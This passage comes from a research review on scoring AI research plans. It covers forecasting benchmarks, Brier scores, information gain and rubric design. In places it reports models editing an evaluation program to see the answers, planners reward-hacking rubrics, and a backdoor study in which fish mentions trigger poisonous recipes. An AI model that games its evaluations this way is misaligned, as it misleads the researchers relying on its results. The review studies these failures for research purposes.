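With these two figures, the square root is about 0.5, so a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as about 0.25, and the average of 0.03 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.06. Noise alone therefore does not explain the weak correlation, though the lack of variation in the scores would lower the measured correlation further. The formula corrects only for random error, not for a judge that consistently rewards the wrong features.

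Differences in execution matter at least as much. DeepSeek-V4's plans had the same average score, 2.84, in sequential mode and with the general-purpose agent, but the success rates were 64% and 48%, respectively. In sequential mode, the agent could revise its plan, so the judge may have scored steps that the agent later dropped. In hierarchical mode, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in about 84% of tasks but finished every step of its plan in only 37%, so in nearly half of the tasks it reached the goal without completing the plan.

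The search mode also had the advantage of trying about three plans per task. To see how much this helped, Oota and colleagues let the general-purpose agent try each household task three times without a plan.

| | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt without a plan | 44.0% | 53.5% |
| Three attempts, judge picks one | 52.6% | 66.4% |
| Three attempts, success if any works | 60.0% | 75.8% |
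| Search mode | 91.8% | 79.6% |

For Qwen3.6, extra attempts could account for most of the difference between search and a single unplanned attempt, if the judge always picked a successful run when there was one. For DeepSeek-V4, they could account for at most a third. A plan's score cannot reflect how many other plans the agent can try.

Finally, these correlations compare plans for different tasks, while someone choosing a plan usually wants to compare plans for the same task. Suppose that a good plan succeeds 95% of the time on easy tasks and 45% of the time on hard ones, and that a poor plan succeeds 85% and 35% of the time. Choosing the good plan adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success on either kind of task. But if all four combinations are equally common, the correlation between plan quality and success is only about 0.10, because most of the variation in success comes from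 luck and the difficulty of the task. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.03 would mean a gain of about 3 points.

A developer would therefore gain little from using this judge to choose between plans for household tasks. Hardly any of the plans were bad, so this doesn't show that plan quality is unimportant. For tasks as simple as washing a mug and putting it in a coffee machine, most models can write an adequate plan, and success depends mainly on carrying it out. Research plans probably vary more in quality, but those who carry them out also vary more in skill.

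### Automated execution of research ideas

Testing whether a plan's score predicts its outcome takes a large sample. Researchers need about 190 plans with both scores and outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. If each plan took as long to carry out as the projects in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the full set would take nearly 20,000 hours.

Agents could do some of this work instead. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a written idea into code, then runs the experiment and returns the result. The model tries ten changes to the existing code and can revise each one up to twice if it does not fit. The first version that fits goes to a cluster of computers to run.

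They used the system on two problems. One was to improve a method for training a small model to solve maths problems. The original method reached 48.0% accuracy. The other was to train a small language model to a given standard as quickly as possible. In their main experiments, three models each proposed 500 ideas for the maths problem and 800 for the speed problem, or 3,900 in total.

Most of these ideas must have been weak. On the maths problem, ideas for new algorithms averaged between 44.5% and 46.5% accuracy, depending on the model that proposed them, which is worse than leaving the method unchanged. The best idea reached 69.4%, slightly above the best result from students on a Stanford course who worked on the same problem (68.8%). On the speed problem, the models cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

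Testing plan scores requires a spread of results like this. A judge could score every idea before the system runs it, and researchers could then check whether the highest-rated ideas did best. Si, Yang and colleagues instead used the results to help the models find better ideas.

Such outcomes can also mislead, because they depend partly on which model writes the code. The system completed 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for the maths problem when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% of the same ideas when GPT-5 wrote it.

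How researchers score ideas whose code doesn't run can determine what they measure. Suppose that 42% of ideas run, that those ideas typically score within 5 percentage points of 45% accuracy, and that the rest score 0. About 98% of the variation in scores then comes from whether the code ran. A judge could predict these scores very well by picking ideas that are easy to program, without knowing which ones improve the method.

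When Si, Yang and colleagues trained a model to propose ideas and gave it a reward of 0 for each failed run, its average reward went up, but its best ideas did not improve. On the speed problem, the same two simple changes made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end.

Automated results can also be wrong. During early development, models changed the program several times in ways that let it see the text it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to redesign the evaluation to prevent this. They did not test larger scales, where an improvement from a small, short experiment may disappear.

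Some of these problems have simple remedies. Researchers can report separately whether an idea ran and how well it did if it ran, and they can give the same ideas to two executors to see which results hold up. Extending the method beyond problems with a single number to improve is harder, because an automated executor can measure accuracy or training time but not whether the experiment answered a question worth asking.

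## Predicting results from the plan alone

Published papers contain the results of many thousands of research plans, so researchers can test how well people or models judge plans without carrying out new ones. They remove the results from a paper, ask a person or a model to predict them from the rest, and compare the predictions with the actual results. Scoring these predictions doesn't require a rubric or agreement among experts. Baig and colleagues' *TASTE* benchmark, by contrast, scores models against experts' preferences.

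### How to mark a forecast

The simplest forecast is a choice between two ideas. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the forecaster picks the idea that did better, and random guessing averages 50%. But accuracy ignores how confident the forecaster is. To decide whether either idea is worth its cost, a laboratory also needs to know how likely it is to succeed, not just which of the two is more promising.

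The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose three forecasters each look at five pairs of ideas, and idea A wins in four of them.

| Stated chance that A wins, every time | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No choice made | 0.25 |
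| 0.8 | 80% | (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5 = 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 80% | (4 × 0.0001 + 0.9801) / 5 ≈ 0.20 |

The last two forecasters pick the same winners, but the overconfident one gets a worse score. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

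A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found that models could discriminate but were poorly calibrated. They asked models how likely various biological hypotheses were, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in cancer cells. Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated the true one higher about three times in four. Yet their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, mainly because their probabilities were too low. A smaller model trained on past results scored better, at 0.177.

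Knowing which results are predictable is also useful. On the natural-science experiments in *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted 14% to 26% of outcomes correctly, and experts predicted about 20%. But the experts were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and on only 5% of those they considered least predictable. The models could not distinguish their reliable predictions from their unreliable ones.

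### Choosing the better of two research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for predicting which of two AI research ideas will do better. A model extracted the ideas and results from conference papers and wrote a description of each idea without its results. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and unfavourably, so the researchers used the papers that introduced those methods to describe them. They paired two ideas only if the same paper reported results for both, because different papers use different settings. The winner was the idea that did better on most of at least three benchmarks.

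This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers over four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%. Each model judged every test pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the same idea both times.

GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with a tool for finding related papers. It scored 77% after training on the winners of the 6,000 earlier pairs. Wen and colleagues may be too harsh in describing the untrained models as no better than random guessing. A model that guessed afresh each time would pick the right idea in both orders only 25% of the time, so a score near 50% could reflect some skill. The untrained models, which included o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

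Wen and colleagues then compared the trained system with 25 experts on 45 pairs about language models. Five experts judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each.

| Forecaster | Correct, of 45 pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

The researchers chose the best experts after seeing their answers to these same pairs, so the 60% overstates the experts' ability. The system's lead of seven pairs over the majority vote could also be luck, since each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The stronger finding is that the experts did poorly. On average, they agreed with their own group's majority 75.1% of the time, only about six percentage points more than five people tossing coins would.

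The most demanding test used 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already carried out, apparently for *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline (the existing method it was meant to beat) and excluded ties, which left 33 pairs. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). No model could have had access to the results in advance, but with so few pairs the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 80%. If most of the new ideas did worse than their baselines, always choosing the baseline would also have worked well.

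### A small model trained on leaderboards

Good forecasts may not require a large model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card. Their 11,488 pairs of ideas came from public leaderboards, each ranking methods by their scores on one benchmark, mostly for language tasks.

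The better idea may depend on the benchmark, which a majority vote across benchmarks can obscure. Using one benchmark at a time avoids this problem. For example, one method for classifying sounds led one leaderboard but trailed on another, and the trained model predicted both results.

The table shows accuracy for the small model Qwen3-8B and for GPT-5. As in Wen and colleagues' test, models had to choose correctly in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

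| Test pairs | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Trained to answer at once | Trained to reason first | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (869 pairs) | 20.1% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| Other fields, 2024 or later (705) | 3.6% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 46.0% |
| Other fields, 2025 only (52) | 3.9% | 53.9% | 57.7% | 48.1% |

The untrained model scored below 25%, largely because it tended to choose the idea in a certain position. Training mostly fixed this. It also gave the small model a large lead over GPT-5 on language tasks, but that lead nearly disappeared in other fields. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best version of the small model scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 before training, but the trained GPT-4.1 scored 77%, though it was trained on pairs built the same way as the test pairs.

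Training improved the Brier score on language tasks from about 0.25 to 0.168. The improvement came from better discrimination, since calibration got worse. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy widened from 9 to 14 percentage points. A laboratory could use such a model to rank ideas but would need to correct its probabilities before calculating a plan's value from them.

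### Predicting how much an idea will help

Predicting how much an idea will change a result is more useful than predicting which of two ideas will do better, because a tiny improvement may not be worth implementing. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on new experiments. They took eight small tasks from past Kaggle competitions, where people try to build the most accurate predictive model. Three language models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions, and 269 of the changes gave usable results. Five models then predicted the new scores.

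Half the time, the researchers asked for changes that would improve the score, and the other half for plausible changes that would worsen it, so that a forecaster couldn't do well just by always predicting improvement. The models proposing changes often got the direction wrong. When asked for improvements, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62%, and Kimi K3 52%.

To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. R² is the square of the correlation between predictions and results. The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change rises by 1. The last column, R² divided by the slope, is how much the actual change rises, on average, when the prediction rises by 1.

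| Forecaster | Direction right | R² | Slope | Actual change per 1 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

Under a simple statistical model, picking the idea that a forecaster ranks highest out of many achieves a fraction √R² of the gain from picking the best idea. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3. Even at 70%, there is good reason to run several ideas.

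Because every slope is below 1, Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large effects. This is true of the changes that turned out to be large, but any uncertain forecaster should predict less extreme changes than those that occur. The last column is more relevant to a laboratory choosing ideas, because the laboratory sees the prediction before the result. In that column, the models' large predictions tend to be too large. When Opus 5.5 predicts a large gain, the laboratory should expect about four-fifths of that gain.

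Some errors were large. GPT-6 Astra proposed making the complexity penalty ten times stronger in a program that identifies dog breeds, expecting the change to do harm. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. Accuracy also varied by task, with an R² for Opus 5.5 of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

The models making these forecasts saw both the plan and the code that implemented each change. Without the code, the three strongest models did somewhat worse, though mostly within the margin of error. The choice of executor mattered little. When Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each carried out the same 66 ideas, their results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation on 58 of them. Most of the other eight ideas left important choices open or had runs that failed. Research plans usually leave more choices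 open than a request to change one setting, so their outcomes probably depend more on the executor. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once in the main test, so some of the apparent forecasting errors may be noise in the results.

### Citations and follow-up experiments as answer keys

A benchmark score doesn't measure whether other researchers found an idea useful. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, as its answer key. The researchers took 38 papers from early 2024 about improving language models' reasoning and ranked them by citation velocity. Models read a description of each paper's core idea and chose between pairs, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with the citation ranking.

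Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when prompted to maximize citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read the introduction and methods, which often hint at the results. The researchers conclude that models lack superhuman research taste, but they had no human scores for comparison. They also warn that citations may reflect a team's fame or access to computing power. Every paper in the set already had at least 20 citations, so the test provides little evidence about whether models can recognize ideas that fail.

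In a test published in July 2026, models saw the main finding of each of four AI safety papers, but not the supporting experiments. They then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any proposal matched a hidden one. A match required the same manipulation and a comparable measurement. The predicted result didn't matter, so the test only measures whether a model can anticipate which experiments researchers ran.

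The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. The second paper showed that a model trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes can seem safe until a prompt mentions fish or the sea. Five of its hidden experiments were about inoculation prompting, the technique of telling a model to misbehave during training so that it won't do so otherwise. None of the models connected the paper's finding to this technique.

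One model suggested reversing the data, so that the fish recipes were harmless and the others poisonous. This seems a sensible experiment for testing whether the effect depends on fish in particular, but it earned no credit because the original researchers had not run it. Rubrics extracted from papers have the same weakness. A budget of 64 proposals also rewards breadth, whereas a laboratory would need to know which few to run.

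### Leaked results and missing failures

A model that has read a paper may remember its result rather than predict it. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve this, because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. Asking them what they remember is also unreliable. In the July 2026 test, Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed to recognize a paper that came out about two months after the model's release.

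Search tools can also leak results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search limited to earlier dates that returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021, so its high ranking hinted at what would happen.

A common check is to compare a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. A drop suggests leakage, but *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) notes that accuracy can also fall because the model's knowledge is out of date. Wen and colleagues used a stricter method, testing only pairs in which at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's cutoff and limiting the search tool to earlier papers.

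Mule and colleagues' main test is less secure, because many of the papers are old and Alibaba has not published a cutoff date for Qwen3, so the model may have seen the results in training. They argue that the untrained model would have scored well if it had memorized the results. This is only partly convincing, because training on thousands of pairs might teach a model to use memorized information that it didn't use before, such as which methods became popular. The 2025 pairs are better evidence, but there are only 52 of them, and the trained model that reasons before answering beat GPT-5 by just five pairs. Bansal and colleagues largely avoided the problem by running new experiments, although their models may have been trained on accounts of what worked in the old competitions.

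Publication bias is harder to remove. Researchers usually report that their own method beat the alternatives, and they seldom publish ideas that failed. A forecaster could do well on published pairs by recognizing which idea is the paper's own. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won, which is some evidence that it did not do this. Still, a forecaster trained on published ideas is trained on few examples of the failures that a laboratory most wants to avoid.

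### Surface cues and benchmark gains

In Mule and colleagues' data, the newer idea usually wins. Always choosing the newer idea, and choosing at random when both came from the same year, would get about 67% of their language pairs right. The descriptions contain no dates, but a model can often estimate an idea's age from its techniques. The small model trained to answer immediately scored 84.9% when the newer idea won, 69.7% when the older one won, and 65.4% when they came from the same year. Another trained model's output sometimes gave an idea's recency as a reason for its choice.

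Mule and colleagues reply that newer methods tend to be better, so a forecaster should take age into account. That is reasonable for predicting leaderboards, but it doesn't help much when a laboratory is choosing between two new ideas. The 65.4% figure is more relevant to that choice.

Wen and colleagues searched more widely for surface cues. They had a model suggest ways the ideas their system preferred might differ from the others, and tested 289 of these. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had the suggested feature and 68.5% when it didn't. The features it favoured included complexity and specialization. The system clearly does more than follow one cue, but a planner who knew its preferences could probably raise a plan's score by adding complexity.

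Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would cover only some research. Wen and colleagues treated the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one, regardless of margin or cost. They also excluded papers that aimed to understand or rethink something, because these don't propose a method that can win. They would probably have excluded the jailbreak study described earlier, since it aims to measure what jailbreaks do to a model's answers.

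### Why a good forecaster can undervalue a null result

That study also shows why predicting results differs from choosing experiments. In the earlier example, researchers first thought the jailbreaks and the refusal training were equally likely to have lowered accuracy. Jailbreaking only the retrained model didn't change those odds, but jailbreaking the original model made them 90% confident in one explanation.

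Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment reduces uncertainty. Its usual unit is the bit, and uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Even odds give 1 bit of uncertainty, and 90% confidence gives 0.47 bits.

| Experiment | Chance of a fall | Best expected Brier score | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
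| Jailbreak the retrained model | 90% | 0.09 | 0 bits |
| Jailbreak the original model | 50% | 0.25 | 0.53 bits |

The forecaster does well on the experiment that teaches nothing, but no better than chance on the one that would nearly settle the question. A laboratory that ranked the experiments by their chance of showing an effect would also choose the uninformative one. In the better experiment, a null result would point to the refusal training as strongly as a fall would point to the jailbreaks. Whether that experiment is worth running depends on what the researchers would do with the result, as explained in the earlier discussion of the value of information.

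Igoe and colleagues tested this difference by giving models a biological hypothesis and 16 possible experiments, then measuring how much the first experiment chosen reduced uncertainty. Random choices gained 0.023 bits. Models that picked an experiment themselves gained at most 0.062 bits, and the model trained to give accurate probabilities did no better than the others. The gain rose to 0.155 bits when the researchers used that model's probabilities to calculate the expected information gain of every experiment and chose the one with the highest.

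The size of the improvement is uncertain, because a version of the same trained model also measured the information gained. When measured by how quickly belief in the right answer rose, the calculation did only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5 to choose. But the trained model did not choose well when asked directly, which suggests that being good at forecasting doesn't automatically make a model good at planning. The calculation also needs a hypothesis and a forecast of what each possible result would imply for it. In the jailbreak study, for example, someone would first have to notice that the refusal training might be the cause.

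## What a plan-quality metric would need to capture

Noticing a rival explanation is one of several things that make a research plan good, and none of the scores described so far covers them all. A metric that covered them all would also need evidence that it measures plan quality and not something that often accompanies it, such as fluent writing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to.

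Many AI benchmarks offer no evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of their validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Measuring what Matters* recommends first defining precisely what is to be measured, then measuring each component separately.

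A plan's quality is defined as its ex ante value, but nobody can calculate that value for most research plans. A metric therefore has to score properties that tend to raise it, and the evidence so far suggests seven of them.

| Property | Definition | How to score it | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The plan deals with every part of the goal and respects every constraint | List the parts and constraints before reading any plan, then check each one | A sound study of half the question |
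| Feasible steps | The named executor can carry out each step with its tools, data and skills | Check each step against a description of the executor, and try out doubtful ones | Datasets that don't exist, or instructions only an expert could follow |
| Discriminating experiments | Rival hypotheses predict different results | Write down what each hypothesis predicts and calculate the expected information gain | Weeks of work that leave the odds unchanged |
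| Checkpoints and stopping rules | Specified results will change or end the work | Look for a time, a measurement, a threshold and an action | Continuing with a failed idea until the money runs out |
| Cost | The expected time, money and computing, allowing for early stopping | Compare the planner's estimate with an independent one | Unaffordable plans and unnecessary steps |
| Checkable expectations | The plan contains forecasts specific enough to mark later | Check the wording now, and calculate Brier scores after the study | Calling any result a success |
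| Permitted, harmless actions | Every action is within the executor's permissions and avoids harm to others | Compare the planned actions with written permissions and likely side effects | Reaching the goal by leaking patient data |

A plan can omit necessary steps or include irrelevant ones. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) uses one set of questions to find steps in a human-written plan that the model's plan lacks, and another to find irrelevant steps in the model's plan. Research plans need both checks, since planners trained on rubrics tend to add unnecessary steps. The checklist should be based on the goal, though, because one based on a single reference plan would penalize sound alternatives.

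A feasibility score means little without a named executor. Of Oota and colleagues' four planning modes, trying several rival plans was the most successful on household tasks for DeepSeek-V4 but the least successful for Gemma-4, at 50%. Partial credit like that proposed by Armony and colleagues also helps.

The mathematics is best developed for choosing experiments that distinguish competing theories. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces expected information gain to a 1956 paper by Lindley, and notes that researchers can calculate an experiment's expected worth before collecting data. In *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs*, Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues (2016) automated the choice of experiment by writing the competing theories as programs and having a computer compare possible experiments. They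 tested the method in two psychology studies.

*BoxingGym* (2025) uses expected information gain to score experiments that language models propose in simulated environments. The simulation supplies the probability of each result, but for a real research plan, an evaluator has to estimate those probabilities and may get them wrong. Rough estimates can still identify a useless experiment. If the 90% and 10% estimates in the jailbreak study became 70% and 30%, testing the original model would gain 0.12 bits instead of 0.53, but testing only the retrained model would still gain nothing.

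Research funders already ask for some of these properties. DARPA, the US defence research agency, assesses proposals using *The Heilmeier Catechism*, a list of eight questions that covers risks, cost, duration, and the mid-term and final "exams" used to check for success. A metric should give credit for a checkpoint only if it could change what happens next, so a plan that just says "We will review progress in week four" should get none for it.

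Forecasts need similar precision. In one prompt from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the forecast must be the median gain from one specified run, on a fixed measure and with a fixed budget, not the best case or an average over repeated runs. A planner who promises "substantial improvements" can hardly be wrong, so that promise should also get no credit. Until the study's results are in, an evaluator can score a forecast only on how checkable it is, not on its accuracy.

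Whether a plan stays within the agent's permissions is closer to a pass-or-fail question than a matter of degree. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do banking work, an agent that fails any mandatory requirement scores 0, however well it does otherwise. An agent can still break a requirement during execution that its plan satisfied, so the run needs monitoring even when the plan scores well.

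### Why length and polish should earn nothing

Extra detail in a plan is useful if it specifies a control or the settings the executor should use. The plan already gets credit for such detail under the seven properties, so separate credit for length or style would either count it twice or reward text that isn't useful.

Planners also learn to exploit such credit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its untrained version when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when they compared the answers without it. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalized wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance.

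A word limit doesn't necessarily solve this, because a planner with less space can still fill it with whatever the rubric rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models on rubrics whose marks are added together, and found that a version with 42% shorter answers did no better on a separate measure of appropriateness.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses a criterion called necessity. An answer gets full marks only if removing any part would noticeably weaken it, and loses marks for sections included only to sound thorough. An evaluator could also have a model rewrite each plan in the same plain template before scoring, then check that the rewrite hasn't added or lost anything. A simple test of the metric is to add a page of padding to a plan and see whether its score changes.

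### Two plans for the same question

Suppose a laboratory has seen a refusal-trained model do worse on maths problems once jailbroken, and wants to know whether the jailbreaks or the training caused the drop. It has 400 hours of computing time, would like to test several models and jailbreaks, and will give the work to an AI agent on an isolated machine.

One planner submits a polished plan:

> This study will measure how jailbreaks affect model capability. We will train three open models to refuse the 1,000 problems in the attached file, then apply the seven jailbreaks in the attached list. We will compare each retrained model's accuracy under every jailbreak with the original model's accuracy without one. If a retrained model still answers more than 5% of the problems without a jailbreak, we will extend its training once and then drop it. We are 80% confident that average accuracy will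 fall by 5 to 20 percentage points. The work will take 350 hours on the isolated machine.

Another submits a plain one:

> We will test one open model, taken before any refusal training, on 300 maths problems with and without three common jailbreaks. If the jailbreaks make it much worse, they are the problem; otherwise, the training is. We expect a drop of at least 5 points and will stop after 100 problems if the answer looks clear. The work needs 20 hours and an isolated machine.

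The table gives illustrative marks from 0 to 4, where 2 is acceptable.

| Property | Polished plan | Plain plan |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 4 | 2 |
| Feasible steps | 4 | 2 |
| Discriminating experiments | 0 | 4 |
| Checkpoints and stopping rules | 3 | 2 |
| Cost | 2 | 4 |
| Checkable expectations | 4 | 2 |
| Permitted, harmless actions | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 21 | 20 |

The polished plan covers more models and jailbreaks, and an agent could follow it without guessing. But its only comparison changes both the training and the jailbreak, so accuracy should fall whichever is responsible, and the laboratory would spend 350 hours confirming what it already knows. The plain plan leaves the choice of jailbreaks to the agent and doesn't define a "clear" answer, but it would still remove about half of the uncertainty, based on the 90% and 10% estimates above.

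### Three ways to combine the marks

A weighted sum multiplies each mark m by a weight w. As a percentage of the maximum, it is

score = 100 × (w₁m₁ + … + w₇m₇) / (4 × (w₁ + … + w₇))

The ranking of the two plans depends on how much weight somebody chooses to give discriminating experiments. With equal weights, the polished plan scores 75 and the plain plan 71. If discriminating experiments count double, the plain plan scores 75 and the polished plan 66.

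Equally weighted properties may also differ in how much they affect the result. Both plans get full marks for permission, so that property has no influence on which one wins. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a related problem in which judges separate good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria, giving those criteria more influence on the total. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adds that a simple sum ignores dependencies between criteria. The polished plan gets credit for covering three models, although repeating an uninformative comparison on three models is little better than doing it once.

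A minimum threshold avoids some of these problems. If every mark must be at least 2, the polished plan fails and the plain one passes. The European Commission combines thresholds with a sum when it scores research proposals. Each proposal needs at least 3 out of 5 on each of three criteria and at least 10 in total, so one that scores 3 on everything fails. Europe's Rail (2025), a European research partnership that uses the same rule, notes that scores normally have no weights, and that any weights affect only the ranking, not whether a proposal passes.

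If a plan must meet a threshold on every property, one wrong mark can fail an acceptable plan. If an acceptable plan has a 5% chance of wrongly failing on each of seven properties, and the errors are independent, it has a 30% chance of failing at least one. With three thresholds, the chance is 14%. It therefore makes sense to reserve thresholds for flaws that no strength can make up for: breaking a hard constraint, exceeding the agent's permissions, or running an experiment that can't answer the question.

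A profile reports the seven marks without ranking the plans, since the polished one is better on four properties and the plain one on two. But it shows where the polished plan went wrong. The fix is to run the same seven jailbreaks on the three original models, which requires no extra training and might fit into the 50 hours left in the budget. The revised plan would probably be better than either submission.

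The best method depends on what the score is for. A laboratory choosing among a few plans can reject those that fail a threshold and read the profiles of the rest. If it has hundreds, it can at least use a weighted sum to decide which ones to read first.

The profile of scores, averaged over many plans, is more useful than the total for diagnosing an agent. Two agents might have the same total even though one plans uninformative experiments and the other ignores its budget, and their developers would need to fix different things.

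Training a model by reinforcement learning normally requires a single reward. A weighted sum is risky because the planner can make up for a serious flaw by earning easier points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained on an additive rubric with changed weights still scored only 25.3 for appropriateness, down from 54.1 before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead sets the reward to 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two of them, and otherwise uses the weighted sum. But with a strict threshold, nearly every early attempt may score 0, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Developers could start with a low threshold and raise it.

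Another option is to multiply the marks, which would give the polished plan 0. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that one mark that is too low can then drag down the entire score.

### One number or several

One argument against a single number is that its weights depend on value judgements, and evaluators may disagree about those even if they agree on all seven marks. Another is that a total can hide a fatal flaw, as it does for the polished plan.

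The total might even mainly reflect which model wrote the plan, since more capable models would probably do better on most of the seven properties and also write better. If so, a laboratory could use the total to choose a model but not to choose among that model's plans. Benchmark scores can have a similar problem. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that standard statistical methods for extracting general abilities from these scores often produced little more than a proxy for model size.

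On the other hand, a laboratory that can afford only one study has to make a single decision from the seven marks. Without a formula, its staff will weigh the marks in their heads, and nobody will be able to inspect the weights. The components don't have to measure the same thing for their total to be useful. For example, doctors rate the condition of newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. Bean and colleagues also accept that combining measures can help when no single one is adequate.

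The best argument for a single number may be that researchers can test its published formula against the plans' results. With enough results, they can estimate the weights from the data instead of choosing them. Publishing the individual scores alongside the combined number would let people with other priorities apply their own weights.

### Designing a validation study

Before anyone carries out a plan, researchers should finalize all the plan scores and publish them with the intended analysis. Judges should see the goal, the plan, a description of the executor and the information the planner had. The plans should include some weak ones, because scores that hardly vary can't predict much.

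The researchers should then assign plans to executors at random. Otherwise the best plans might go to the best teams, and the researchers would credit the score for results that came from the teams' skill. They should also run at least some plans several times. When Li and colleagues gave the same model the same plan twice, the recorded outcome of its next few actions differed in 0% to 18% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks.

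With several executors and repeated runs, researchers can divide each result into parts:

result = overall average + plan effect + executor effect + plan–executor match + chance

The plan effect is how much better or worse than average a plan does across executors. The match term covers plans that suit one executor better than another. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses statistical models of this general kind to divide up the variation in benchmark results. HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, handles data in which repeated runs are grouped by task and tasks by subject area.

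Some of the variation between runs that looks like chance is measurement noise. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) separates this noise from real variation by evaluating each finished product several times. If single evaluations of the same product have variance σ², then the average of M evaluations varies across products by τ² + σ²/M, where τ² is the real variation between runs. Subtracting σ²/M gives an estimate of τ². This estimate was negative in 9 of the 117 configurations studied, which means that those runs differed no more than measurement noise alone would explain. A study of research plans could use the same method by having several reviewers grade each finished paper independently.

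Runs that fail completely need separate treatment. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) first analyses whether a run clears a basic hurdle, then how well it scores if it does. Selecting runs by outcome can bias the second analysis, so the paper also reports figures for all runs.

### How many plans the study needs

The usual formula for the number of plans needed to detect a correlation r is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / C)² + 3, where C = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

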